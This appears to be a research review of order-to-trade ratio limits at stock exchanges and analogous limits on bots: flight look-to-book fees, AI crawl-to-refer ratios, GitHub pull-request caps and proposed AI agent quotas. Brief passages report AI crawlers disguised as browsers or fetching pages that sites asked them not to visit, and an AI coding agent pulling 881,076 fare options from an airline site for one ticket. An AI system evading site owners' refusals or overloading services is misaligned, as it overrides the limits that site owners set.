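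According to the Government Office for Science study, the European Parliament wanted each firm's ratio calculated across all the venues it uses. RTS 9 instead has each venue calculate its own ratio, and an exchange has records only of the orders it receives. A combined ratio would need a regulator that collects records from every venue. Canada had such a regulator, so traders in Canadian stocks could not avoid its fee by moving to another domestic exchange.

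Even a combined ratio would miss trading away from public exchanges. In *Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, a review for the British government, Farmer and Skouras proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions about once a second. They warned that brokers' internal matching systems could be used to bypass the new rules. A message limit carries the same risk.

### Choosing when to send

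A monthly ratio lets a firm offset days of heavy messaging with quieter ones. Suppose a firm in Oslo made 1,000 trades on each of 21 trading days, and sent 300 countable messages per trade on two volatile days and 40 on the others. Its ratio for the month would be about 65, under the limit of 70. If the exchange had applied the same limit daily, the firm would have owed NOK 23,000 for those two days.

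Jørgensen and colleagues checked whether traders with a high order-to-trade ratio deliberately delay their trading in a stock until late in the month. They report that members with a high ratio in the first half of September 2012 lowered it in the second half, but by only about 3% on average.

Measuring the ratio daily removes this flexibility, but it also counts breaches by market makers who had good reason to reprice on a volatile day. Exchanges that charge daily therefore tend to forgive a few breaches. Eurex charges nothing for up to three breaches a month in a product, so a firm could send as many messages as its throttles allow on three days of its choosing. CME limits this by not forgiving days when a firm's ratio was more than six times its limit.

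Nasdaq didn't count orders that arrived outside regular trading hours, even if they traded later, so a firm could have sent its wasteful orders before 9:30 in the morning. Nasdaq wasn't worried about this, since its systems were quiet then. It was more concerned that counting these orders would penalize firms that behaved acceptably during the day, because few orders trade outside regular hours.

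### Becoming a market maker

Xetra allows market makers ten times the ratio it allows ordinary members, and Vienna allows them 2,000 times the ordinary ratio in bonds. A firm that keeps hitting the ordinary limit therefore has a reason to register as a market maker.

If market-maker status comes with a real duty to quote, the exchange gets quotes in return for the higher limit. Firms can exploit the status when the duties are light or the exemption covers everything they do. A firm could post wide quotes for the minimum time and use its higher limit to chase price gaps. Eurex deals with this by tying the size of the allowance to how well the firm quotes, and China's financial futures exchange exempts market makers only in contracts that they must quote. SEBI's new exemption covers only orders sent for market making, so the exchanges have to work out which of a firm's orders qualify.

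There is no evidence on how often firms register as market makers to escape a cap. India's 2012 rules exempted designated market makers, but Aggarwal and colleagues' sample included none, because at the time only some thinly traded index contracts had them.

### What researchers can see

Most of these methods would show up only in data that identify who is behind each order, and researchers rarely get such data. Friederich and Payne couldn't estimate the fees firms owed because their data didn't name the member behind each order. Aggarwal and colleagues knew whether an order came from an institution, a firm trading its own money or someone else, but not who the trader was. The Oslo data gave each member an anonymous code, but a trading firm that used two brokers would have had its orders mixed into both brokers' totals.

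Farmer and Skouras make the same complaint about research on fast trading generally. Any order-level data set shows when a firm moves orders into an exempt band, because the order prices change, but account splitting and self-trading can't be detected without knowing who owns the accounts. The observed cases are therefore a poor guide to which methods firms use most.

The fall in the number of high-frequency accounts in China is hard to interpret, because some accounts may have closed instead of slowing down to stay below the threshold.

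Exchanges and regulators know who their members are. CONSOB calculated the order-to-trade ratio of every firm in Milan before and after the charge. It could therefore have checked whether the heavy senders' ratios fell because they sent fewer orders or made more trades, but the published averages don't separate the two.

### When avoidance is the aim

Exchanges can fairly reply to much of this that they want firms to avoid the fee. Nasdaq told the SEC that "ideally, the fee will be applied to no one". Jørgensen and colleagues compare such fees to a rush-hour road toll, which succeeds if people drive at other times, even if it raises no money. In June 2010 India's NSE reported a "notable" fall in order-to-trade ratios, then lowered its charge and raised the threshold at which firms had to pay it.

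This defense works when a firm fixes a faulty program or stops sending orders it never needed, but it doesn't cover every way of lowering the ratio. Nasdaq listed three acceptable ways: sending fewer orders, pricing them closer to the market, or having more of them trade. A firm that buys single shares to raise its trade count has used the third, and its message traffic has risen slightly. Farmer and Skouras make a related objection to ratio rules, that they push firms into trades they wouldn't otherwise want, with no clear benefit to the public.

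Sending fewer orders is not always an improvement. The fee in Milan raised almost no money, which is what an exchange would want if it hoped firms would avoid the fee by sending fewer orders. But other investors seem to have been trading against some of the orders that firms dropped.

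## Did the limits reduce quote stuffing and instability?

Firms can lower their order-to-trade ratios without sending fewer messages, so a lower ratio is weak evidence that a market has become safer. Regulators worried about traders who deliberately flood an exchange with messages, and about crashes like the one in May 2010. Economists have measured these floods and simulated crashes, but mostly in studies separate from those on fees and caps.

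### How a burst slows other traders

An exchange's computers handle messages in turn, so a cancellation that arrives behind 10,000 other messages has to wait for them. In the US, the Securities Information Processor (SIP) combines the best prices from every exchange into one public feed. Brokers who rely on it see prices slightly later than firms that buy a direct feed from each exchange, and a flood of messages adds to the delay.

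Gao and Mizrach (2017), in *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality*, used Nasdaq's message records to measure the delay. In 2015 and 2016, it took about 80,000 extra messages across the whole exchange to slow the SIP by one millisecond, but only 268 rapid cancellations in a single stock.

Someone buying shares for a pension won't notice a one-millisecond delay, but a fast firm can use it to trade at the old price. In January 2017 the SEC fined Citadel Securities $22.6 million over two programs that, according to Gao and Mizrach, exploited the gap between the SIP and the direct feeds. The case didn't involve quote stuffing, but it shows that firms can profit from the gap.

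### How researchers find the bursts

Gao and Mizrach went through about 7,000 US securities minute by minute from 2008 to 2016. They counted a minute as quote stuffing if it met three conditions:

- Rapid cancellations were at least 30 standard deviations above their average for the same minute over the previous 22 trading days.
- There were at least 500 of them.
- Reuters carried no news about the company on that day, the day before or the day after.

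Suppose a stock usually has 300 rapid cancellations between 11:02 and 11:03, with a standard deviation of 50. That minute counts only if it has at least 1,800 rapid cancellations.

The rule flags only bursts that are unusual for that time of day. One burst raises the 22-day average and standard deviation so much that a second burst at the same time of day would have to be more than six times as large as the first to be flagged. The rule would therefore flag a program that flooded the same stock at 11:02 every morning only once.

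In the minute after a burst, the median spread on Nasdaq was 23.4 basis points, compared with 20.0 in the same minute of the day before. In the most volatile tenth of cases, prices moved by at least 1.1% in that minute, compared with 0.4% the day before. Volatility also rose on three other exchanges. But trading rose too, as you would expect if an event that Reuters didn't report had affected the stock. A comparison with the previous day can't show whether the burst caused the volatility or the same event caused both.

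*Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) found bursts of quoting on every trading day of 2010. More than 74% of US-listed securities had at least one burst that year. It too found that liquidity fell while trading costs and short-term volatility rose during the bursts.

Gai, Yao and Ye looked for signs of deliberate congestion on Nasdaq. The exchange divided its stocks among six channels by the alphabetical order of their ticker symbols, which has little to do with a company's business. Stocks on the same channel therefore had no obvious reason to be busy at the same moments, unless traders were flooding one stock to slow down others. The researchers found that message traffic within a channel did move together abnormally closely. They also found that when two upgrades made Nasdaq faster, cancellations rose from 26 to 32 per trade, short-term volatility rose, depth fell and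 spreads didn't improve.

David, in *Know Thy Model*, criticizes the channel result, objecting that Gai, Yao and Ye counted messages that led to trades, which aren't quote stuffing. David also objects that they treated the channels as alike, when a small share of stocks generates most of the messages. A channel might look coordinated because it carries a few very busy stocks.

### Deliberate floods and accidental ones

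Even a genuine burst of messages may be an accident. Egginton and colleagues describe two programs that keep responding to each other's quotes, producing thousands of messages that nobody intended. Hasbrouck's *High-Frequency Quoting* finds that rapid swings in US quotes look more like competition than manipulation. Two sellers undercut each other a cent at a time until there is no profit left, then one jumps back to a higher price and the cycle restarts. Hasbrouck estimates that the swings still cost slow traders, those who take more than 0.8 seconds to react, about 1.8 basis points, or $1.80 on a $10,000 order.

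The enforcement record is thin, and one prominent case concerned layering rather than quote stuffing. In 2010 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, fined Trillium Brokerage Services and nine of its traders $2.26 million for entering fake orders on one side of the market so that others would think the price was about to move. Layering doesn't require many messages. A trader who enters 20 fake offers to sell, buys once and cancels the 20 has sent 21 orders for one trade, well within Milan's allowance of 100.

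Quote stuffing can also fit under most limits. A burst of 500 cancellations in a minute averages about eight a second, while a single Eurex session can send up to 250 a second. A throttle would catch such a burst only if the messages were packed into a fraction of a second. In Milan, a firm that made 1,000 trades a day could have sent 200 such bursts within its free daily allowance.

### Bursts before and after a limit

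Gao and Mizrach's yearly counts are close to a before-and-after comparison. They found an average of 673 bursts a day in 2008 and 917 in 2011. The average fell to 664 in 2012 and was about 200 from 2013 to 2016.

The timing of the fall fits the fee for high order-to-trade ratios that Nasdaq introduced in July 2012, and the counts come from Nasdaq's data. But Gao and Mizrach link the fall to a decline in high-frequency trading, which industry reports had noted. Other figures don't suggest the fee changed everyday behavior. The SEC's estimate of cancellations per trade in Nasdaq-traded stocks rose from 17.6 in 2012 to 19.5 in 2013.

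Some of the fall may also come from how they measured bursts. If ordinary cancellations become more numerous and more variable, a burst has to be larger to stand 30 standard deviations above them. On their broader measure, which includes exchange-traded funds, cancellations per trade on Nasdaq tripled between 2008 and 2013, so a burst that counted in 2008 might not have counted in 2013.

A better test would apply the same rule for detecting quote stuffing to exchanges with and without a fee, before and after the fee began. The studies of Canada, Italy, Norway and India didn't do this. *Order Execution Quality in Equity Options Markets* (Griffith, 2017) studied both a cancellation fee and quote stuffing, but in separate parts of the dissertation.

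Griffith studied a fee that the Philadelphia options exchange, owned by Nasdaq, proposed in August 2010. The fee would charge professional traders for cancelling all-or-none orders, which trade in full or not at all, because these orders were using up the exchange's computing capacity. Griffith compared the exchange with Nasdaq's other options market before and after the fee. The share of orders that traders cancelled fell by 26 percentage points more in Philadelphia, and the share that traded rose by 16.3 points more. The spread that traders actually paid also fell by 0.2% of the price. These effects are large for such a narrow fee, so something else may have changed in Philadelphia at the same time.

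The table sets the main results side by side. A dash means that they don't cover the outcome.

| Scheme | Messages | Liquidity | Volatility | Quote stuffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2012 | Down | Wider spreads, cheaper very large orders | Slightly up, without a comparison group | – |
| Italy, 2012 | Heavy senders' ratios down | Less depth | Up, probably because of the debt crisis | – |
| Oslo, 2012 | Little change | No clear change | No clear change | – |
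| India, 2009 | Ratio down | Better | Down | – |
| India, 2012 | No clear change | Narrower spreads, little else | Down | – |
| Philadelphia options, 2010 | Cancellations down | Better | – | – |
| China, 2023–24 | – | – | – | Abnormal-trading alerts down nearly 60% in three months |

Only the Chinese figure comes close to measuring quote stuffing. It is the regulator's own count of alerts, which also cover other behavior, and it has no comparison group.

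As in India in 2009, the Philadelphia exchange had complained that orders that rarely traded were straining its system, and liquidity improved after the charge. Removing such orders may help other traders even if the senders meant no harm.

### A market maker in a storm

A market could have fewer wasteful orders and still be more fragile if the fee drives market makers away when prices start to jump. *High Frequency Market Making* (Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam, 2017) studies this with a mathematical model.

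In the model, a stock's value jumps up or down at random moments. A fast market maker can change its quotes only at random moments too, but these come more often the faster it is. If the value jumps before the market maker can react, someone trades against its outdated quote. The market maker also gets imperfect hints about the next customer, and moves its quotes further apart when it expects one in a hurry.

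Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam then charge the market maker a tax, set as a percentage of the order's value, each time it cancels. In calm markets, the market maker makes many of its cancellations in response to the hints. The tax makes it less profitable to keep widening quotes for impatient customers, so the market maker stays at the best prices more of the time and the average spread narrows. The gain is small, at most about 4% in their calculations, even with a tax of 0.1%.

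When prices are volatile, the tax has the opposite effect. The market maker quotes less and the spread is wider than without the tax, probably because each new quote is more likely to need cancelling, so the tax acts as a charge for posting it. Minimum resting times, which forbid traders to cancel an order until it has stood for a set period, produce the same pattern. The other two rules tested were a tax on trades and a different way of sharing trades among market makers. None of the four made quoting hold up better in volatile markets.

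Real schemes differ from this tax in two ways, with opposite effects. Most have a free allowance. A market maker that stays within it on calm days has no reason to quote differently then, so the gain in calm markets disappears, but on a volatile day it may exceed the allowance and pay. But an exchange can also relax the limit when prices are moving, as Eurex does by raising its daily message limits up to fourfold. The model's tax stays the same in all conditions, so the result is a good argument for Eurex's adjustment and a weaker one against message fees in general.

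### Simulated flash crashes

*Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2016) simulates a whole market. Slow traders follow either price trends or their estimate of what the share is worth. Fast traders act when the latest price change is large enough, and cancel orders they expect to lose money on. The price sometimes plunges by 5% or more and then recovers, even though no crash is programmed into the simulation.

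The simulations charged fast traders for cancelling, at rates from 0.01% to 1%. Orders expired free of charge after a set time, so a longer order lifetime meant that more cancellations incurred the fee. The table gives averages over 50 runs of 1,200 minutes each. The last column multiplies the two before it, as a rough estimate of the time the market spent in a crash.

| Life of fast traders' orders | Fee | Crashes per run | Average length (minutes) | Total minutes |
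|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | None | 4.6 | 7.1 | 33 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01% | 2.2 | 17.1 | 38 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1% | 1.8 | 9.3 | 16 |
| 20 minutes | 1% | 2.1 | 12.1 | 26 |
| Whole run | None | 3.9 | 7.4 | 29 |
| Whole run | 0.01% | 1.0 | 27.0 | 27 |
| Whole run | 0.1% | 1.0 | 17.8 | 18 |
| Whole run | 1% | 0 | – | 0 |

When orders expired after one minute, hardly any cancellations incurred the fee. Crashes did not become rarer. Their average number rose from 4.7 to between 6.3 and 7.0, though Jacob Leal and Napoletano found no significant difference.

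With longer-lived orders, the fee made crashes rarer but slower to end. Fast traders cause crashes in this market by leaving wide gaps between buying and selling prices while most of their orders are on the selling side. They also end crashes by posting new orders at sensible prices. A fee makes them leave old orders in the book, and after a plunge many of those orders are still priced near the bottom, which holds the price down. At the lowest fee, the total time spent in a crash hardly changed.

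In the simulation, a rule that halted trading before the price could move 5% necessarily eliminated crashes, because a 5% drop is part of the simulation's definition of a crash. Halting trading after the drop lengthened the average crash from 7 minutes to 13.

The simulation differs greatly from any real exchange. Its shortest unit of time is a minute, so it can't represent quote stuffing, and its fast traders have no other market to go to. Still, in both the simulation and Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam's model, a cancellation fee weakens fast traders' contribution when it is most needed.

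### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A ratio limit also works only against dangerous programs that send many orders per trade. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a faulty program that did not send many orders per trade. It ran on August 1, 2012, at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. A technician copied it to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The signal that activated the new code on the others activated the old code on the eighth. The old code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. But Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code, so the eighth server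 kept trading after customers' orders were complete.

In 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

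The SEC reported that Knight sent "more than 4 million" orders, so its order-to-trade ratio was probably close to one. Knight would have had to send 400 million orders to exceed Milan's allowance. Under RTS 9, which subtracts one from the ratio, Knight would have scored near zero, about the best possible score.

A gateway throttle might not have stopped Knight's orders either. Four million orders in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second. If the router had spread them evenly over ten exchanges, each would have received about 150 a second, which one large Eurex session could carry. A firm of Knight's size presumably had many sessions.

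The EU's repeated automated execution throttle, which shuts off a strategy after a set number of runs, fits the fault better. Knight traded almost 19,000 times per customer order. If its router had stopped after 1,000 trades for any one order, it would have made at most 212,000 trades, about 5% of the number it made.

Knight also had its own $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the router. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cutoff would have triggered almost at once. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in. A US rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders since July 2011. Before trading opened that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code,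 but nobody acted on them.

The research review *What do we know about high frequency trading* also matches remedies to problems, recommending kill switches for failures like Knight's and fees where excessive messages impose costs on others. It warns that a fee on messages may act like a tax on trading and make prices more volatile.

### The Foresight verdict

The British government's Foresight project, which commissioned Friederich and Payne's pilot study and Farmer and Skouras's review, was skeptical of limits on order-to-trade ratios in its final report, published in October 2012. It judged them a blunt measure that would catch useful strategies along with abusive ones, and thought a single ratio was unlikely to suit every market. It said a high enough limit might do little harm, and a ratio aimed directly at harmful quotes might help against manipulation, but there was too little research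 to recommend one. The project was more favorable to circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far.

Later work mostly supports this. Friederich and Payne's full study supported the worry that limits could hurt useful strategies, and Khomyn and Putniņš's estimates supported the doubts about using a single ratio.

The improvements in India in 2009 and Philadelphia in 2010 are harder to reconcile with the project's skepticism. Philadelphia's charge applied to only one type of order, though, which fits the project's suggestion that a rule could work if it targeted the right orders.

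### Too few crashes to count

None of the studies of real exchanges could have detected an effect on crashes. If a market has a severe crash once every five years on average, the chance of at least one occurring during a four-month study is about 6%. Even twenty years of data wouldn't be enough. Over that time, an exchange could expect four crashes without a limit and two with a limit that halved the risk, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

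Single events are weak evidence of whether the caps work. The EU had required ratio caps for more than four years when Nordic share prices crashed in 2022, so the caps don't prevent every crash. Nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without them.

Sudden drops in single stocks happen far more often, and researchers could count them before and after a new rule, as Gao and Mizrach counted bursts. They could also measure the shares on offer in the worst minutes of each month. The studies of message charges mostly averaged spreads, depth and volatility over whole days or months, so slight improvements on 60 ordinary days can hide one very bad afternoon.

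## Limits on bots based on how many requests lead to a result

Airlines, websites and software projects have the same complaint about bots that exchanges had about automated traders. A bot can search for flights, copy web pages or submit code thousands of times for each booking, visitor or accepted contribution. An action-to-outcome ratio is the number of actions an automated agent takes per completed result. Travel companies charge for high ratios, website owners mostly only measure them, and the largest code-hosting site limits submissions without calculating a ratio.

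### Searches per booking

Travel companies call their version the look-to-book ratio, which is searches divided by bookings. An airline often has to check live seat availability, rules and bundles before it can quote a price, and it earns nothing unless someone buys.

Duffel sells software that travel sellers use to search for and book flights. Under Duffel's *What is Excess Search*, a seller gets 1,500 free searches for each booking it makes in a month and pays half a cent for each search above that. A seller with 10 bookings and 25,000 searches has an allowance of 15,000 and owes $50 for the rest. This is a ratio charge like Milan's, except that Duffel doesn't mention a maximum bill. For a seller with a single booking, the fee would be:

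| Searches | Excess searches | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | $0 |
| 10,000 | 8,500 | $42.50 |
| 20,000 | 18,500 | $92.50 |
| 200,000 | 198,500 | $992.50 |

The fee applies to sellers who rely on Duffel's arrangements with airlines. Travel agents accredited by IATA, the airlines' trade body, can use their own contracts instead, and most airlines set ratios in those too, according to Duffel's *Is there any limit to how many searches I can make*. Duffel warns that its limit may not suit price comparison sites or calendars showing a month of fares. One such calendar can take about 450 requests, so a fourth calendar would use up the allowance from a booking.

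Law Insider's *Look to Book Ratio* collects similar clauses from other contracts. Navitaire, which makes airline reservation software, could bill a customer whose ratio exceeded 80 in a month. The travel site Orbitz owed its flight search supplier, ITA, a fee for each query above an allowed ratio. ITA applied the limit to Orbitz's sites as a group and also to each site that Orbitz ran under another company's brand, so bookings on other sites couldn't offset excess queries on one of those branded sites. The prices are blacked out in the public copies of both contracts.

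### What AI agents did to the ratio

Airlines handled 100 to 200 searches per ticket in 2005 and 10,000 to 20,000 by mid-2026, according to rough estimates by Burke, who works for the flight data company OAG, in *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture*. Most of the growth came before AI agents, as comparison sites sent each customer's query to many airlines and travel agents at once and online travel agents then added features like the month calendar.

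The effect of AI agents is harder to measure because the best-known figure is a forecast. PhocusWire's *You thought 20,000 search transactions for one ticket sold was bad* predicted that AI assistants could push the ratio past 200,000 "as early as this year". Burke dates a similar PhocusWire projection to early 2025, but Burke's own estimate for mid-2026 is still 10,000 to 20,000, with 200,000 again expected within the year. Some airlines may already have reached that level, since Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches* reports ratios of hundreds of thousands to one "in some cases". Agents also check hotel rates around the clock, but no comparable hotel figure seems to be public.

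Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* describes an extreme case in which Kiruba Shankar, an insurance technology founder, used the AI agent Claude Code to pull 881,076 fare options from the Etihad Airways website to find one ticket. One search can return dozens of fare options. If each search returned 50, the agent made about 17,600 searches, which would cost about $80 at Duffel's rate. But look-to-book charges apply only to companies that have signed a contract, and Shankar went straight to the airline's website, so there was no seller to bill.

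### Do the search fees work?

No published study seems to have measured how these fees affect searches, bookings or fares. The available figures come from companies selling other remedies. Sabre, a large booking network, says its system for reusing stored prices cut look-to-book ratios by up to 28%. A filter from its rival Amadeus blocked more than 70% of irrelevant requests at one trial airline. Burke doubts that either product covers fares on airlines' own websites. OAG also has a stake, since it argues for showing early-stage shoppers a rough price range instead of an exact fare.

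A seller can lower its ratio by storing old prices and searching less. That saves the airline some computing, but a traveler may click on a fare and find that the price has changed. A seller could also make bookings just to raise its count. Each booking earns free searches worth $7.50, so such a booking saves the seller money only if it costs less than that after any refund. Duffel also charges a fee on every confirmed order, so this would rarely save money, and there are no documented cases of it.

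The ratio may also count the wrong thing. An airline that receives 200,000 searches per booking but answers 99% of them from stored price ranges calculates 2,000 full offers per booking. An airline that receives 20,000 searches per booking and has no stored prices calculates ten times as many. IATA's *Look-to-Book* (2025), a summary of a white paper written with 14 airlines, 11 technology providers and 8 sellers, therefore proposes counting full offers or computing effort per order. RTS 9 gives different messages different weights, but none of the exchange rules charges for the computing a message uses.

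Steve Clagg, a consultant writing in Business Travel News, reports that engineers blame the high ratios of searches to bookings on bad design. They say a well-built agent would compare 10,000 options on its own computers and ask the airline only about the best five. Clagg accepts that this is possible but thinks companies that can bill for extra searches have little reason to build such an agent. A fee on whoever runs the agent would at least give them a reason to build it this way.

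### Pages copied per visitor

Website owners used to let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent readers back. AI assistants often answer the question themselves, so fewer people click through. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of about a fifth of websites, tracks this with a crawl-to-refer ratio. *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, by Belson and Rhea, defines it as the number of web pages requested by a company's crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) divided by the number of page visits that arrive from that company's sites. Cloudflare identifies these visits by the "Referer" header, in which a browser names the page where the user clicked.

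Cloudflare's figures for 2026, compiled in SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), show how unstable the ratio is:

| Company | January | July | October 1–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | No visits counted |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In October the ratio was 55 for Baidu, 39 for Microsoft, 15 for Yandex, 9.5 for ByteDance and 3.0 for DuckDuckGo. SEOmator, which sells tools for improving search rankings, attributes Anthropic's drop mainly to its assistant, Claude, sending more people to the sites it cites. Perplexity also sends visitors, but its crawling grew much faster than its referrals.

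The October jump in OpenAI's ratio was mostly a change in measurement. Links in ChatGPT stopped passing on the referrer header, so Cloudflare could no longer tell where many visitors had come from. SEOmator could see this on its own site because ChatGPT also adds a tag to its links. Tagged visits rose 48% from September to October, while the share that carried the header fell from about half to almost none within two weeks. This is a small sample of one site, but the drop came in the same weeks that Cloudflare's ratio for OpenAI rose from 361 to 1,995.

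An exchange matches every trade itself, so it can count how many orders lead to one. A website can count the pages a crawler takes, but it depends on someone else's software to send the header showing where a visitor came from. Belson and Rhea note that clicks in Claude's app don't carry this header, and they believe the same is true of other apps, so the published ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. An AI company could therefore lower its ratio by passing on the header, without sending any more visitors.

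A company could also keep some of its crawling out of the count by disguising its crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler that looked like an ordinary browser, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Pages taken that way would not appear in Perplexity's ratio.

### Blocking and charging crawlers

Cloudflare measures the crawl-to-refer ratio but doesn't enforce a limit on it. It also offers large customers a dashboard with ratios for their own sites, which counts referrals through link tags instead of the Referer header. Cloudflare's documentation, *Business Insights*, states that the dashboard "does not provide controls". Lee and Payne, in *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights*, suggest that publishers use the ratios in licensing negotiations, for instance to show an AI company that it takes far more than another company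 that already pays.

Cloudflare's blocking tools sort crawlers by purpose, so site owners can set separate rules for bots that build search indexes, bots that collect training data and agents that fetch pages for a user (Cloudflare, 2026). Since September 15, 2026, new sites have blocked training bots and agents by default on pages with ads. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes a new "Accountable" label, under an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that lets sites stay in search results while refusing AI training.

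Blocking bots by purpose is sensible because a training crawler cannot send visitors, so its ratio of requests to referrals reflects only how much it crawls. But it also applies the same default to an agent that fetches one page for one user as to one that fetches thousands.

Some site owners block crawlers based on their ratio of requests to visitors. PatronView, a database for donor research, measured a ratio of 35,000 to 1 for Claude-SearchBot, the crawler that builds Anthropic's search index, and blocked it. The crawler had requested 420,680 pages in a week, according to PPC Land, which implies a denominator of about 12. Those 12 may not be human visitors, since PPC Land traces the ratio to counts from two Anthropic bots, and the second bot fetches pages for users. PatronView also blocked Amazon's crawler, solely because it made about 117,000 requests a day.

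Most sites don't seem to choose which bots to refuse based on the ratio. Site owners list unwelcome bots in a file called robots.txt, and SEOmator cites a Cloudflare scan of 4,367 of these files from leading domains in October. OpenAI's training crawler was refused in 14.6% of them and Anthropic's in 13.0%. Mistral's fetcher had the worst ratio of all but wasn't among the 40 bots most often refused. Perplexity's crawler was refused in 375 files and expressly allowed in 360. These files are only requests, and PPC Land cites a measurement by TollBit that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe had reached addresses that sites had asked them not to visit.

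Cloudflare also tried charging crawlers for each page. Its Pay Per Crawl system let publishers admit a crawler for free, block it or charge it a set price, according to PPC Land. In July 2026 Cloudflare moved to Pay Per Use, which CFOtech Australia says is intended to pay publishers when their content appears in results or otherwise creates value. Pay Per Crawl resembles Canada's per-message fee, while Pay Per Use charges for the outcome, so a crawler that copies a page but never uses it would pay nothing.

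Economists have studied the effect of blocking crawlers, but not of ratio limits. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The researchers used data on people's browsing, so the loss wasn't just a drop in bot visits. They attribute it mainly to publishers being less visible in AI answers, and a ratio based on clicks can't measure that visibility. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at 23% of monthly visits for large publishers, so the estimate depends heavily on the sample and method.

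### Limits on code and bug reports

People contribute to open-source software by sending pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review. AI tools have made pull requests quick to write but not to review. Schmalbach, a software developer, mentions that the Kyverno project once received 20 in 15 minutes.

In June 2026, GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, began letting projects cap how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. A contributor at the limit must close a pull request or have one merged into the project before opening another, according to GitHub (2026). Maintainers can exempt people they trust.

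A cap on open pull requests sets no ratio, but it adjusts to how fast the maintainers work. If a project allows each contributor three open pull requests and deals with each one in a day, a contributor can send about 90 a month, but only three if each one takes a month. The cap makes contributors wait when their changes are ignored, more directly than any order-to-trade rule does.

The cap is also easy to evade. A contributor can close a pull request and immediately open another, and so could send 20 in 15 minutes, although only three would be waiting for review at any time. Drafts don't count toward the limit, and a person with several accounts could presumably have an allowance on each. Unless the maintainers step in, GitHub's limit is the same for a contributor whose last 50 changes were rejected as for one whose last 50 were accepted.

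Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, come closer to a limit based on past acceptance. HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform, has let companies require a minimum average score on a researcher's previous reports, while allowing people below it a few trial reports. Researchers can game such a score by sending easy reports they are sure of and holding back doubtful ones, some of which would have been valuable. A researcher with a bad record can also start again under a new name, so the trial allowance has to be small.

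Some projects have given up on filtering. According to heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop*, the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty because of the number of AI-generated reports. Ghostty, another software project, accepts pull requests by invitation only. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, instead requires a person to test and understand each AI-assisted change and answer reviewers' comments. Schmalbach points out that extra hurdles also put off beginners, who sometimes learn by sending in rough work.

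### Weaker evidence than the exchanges have

The better exchange studies had records of individual messages, a known start date and a comparison group, so they could measure effects on people the rules didn't target. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of a look-to-book fee or a limit on pull requests. Airlines and their suppliers hold the search data, and most of the published numbers come from companies with a commercial interest.

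The crawl-to-refer data are better in one respect, because Cloudflare names the companies and publishes figures every month, while exchange researchers usually had only anonymous codes for traders, or no codes at all. But there is no limit on the ratio, so the figures can't show how one would change behavior.

GitHub's cap would be the easiest to study because anyone can see pull requests to public projects, and projects can adopt the cap at different times. Researchers could compare projects that adopted it with similar ones that didn't, counting accepted changes and first-time contributors as well as total submissions. This comparison could overstate the cap's effect, because maintainers will tend to turn it on just after a flood of submissions, when the number would probably have fallen anyway.

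## What exchange experience implies for quotas on AI agents

Researchers who study large groups of interacting AI agents have begun to borrow ideas from financial markets, mostly trading halts and transaction taxes. The closest equivalent to exchanges' message rules would be an agent action quota, which would limit how many actions an AI agent, or whoever runs it, may take in a period.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

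*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and others, 2025) uses the 2010 flash crash as an example of fast programs reacting to each other in a runaway loop. It suggests that regulators could force agents to pause when their joint behavior passes set thresholds, and cites the 2010 trading halt as a precedent. For the most important systems, it also suggests limiting how many agents can interact, perhaps with something like congestion pricing, where the charge rises with traffic. Exchanges, by contrast, have mostly limited what each connection can send and then sold firms more connections.

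*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and others, predicts that people's AI assistants will haggle with each other at ever higher speeds to get better deals. It calls this "high-frequency negotiation", after high-frequency trading, and warns that a crash among agents could spill over into the ordinary economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, predicts "agentic spam", such as constant polling of a service or brute-force bargaining, because an extra action costs an agent almost nothing. It suggests a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, citing the Tobin tax on financial transactions. Spam rarely leads to a completed transaction, so a tax on transactions alone would miss most of it. The proposed tax on every interaction is closer to Canada's per-message fee, after which spreads widened for everyone.

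Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers that first raise costs or cut request limits for the fastest agents, and end with a full pause. Eurex does the opposite and raises its limits in volatile markets. If the fastest agents are the ones keeping offers current, charging them more in a crisis could leave everyone else with worse prices. If they are stuck in a loop, charging them more is the right response, but their action counts look the same in both cases.

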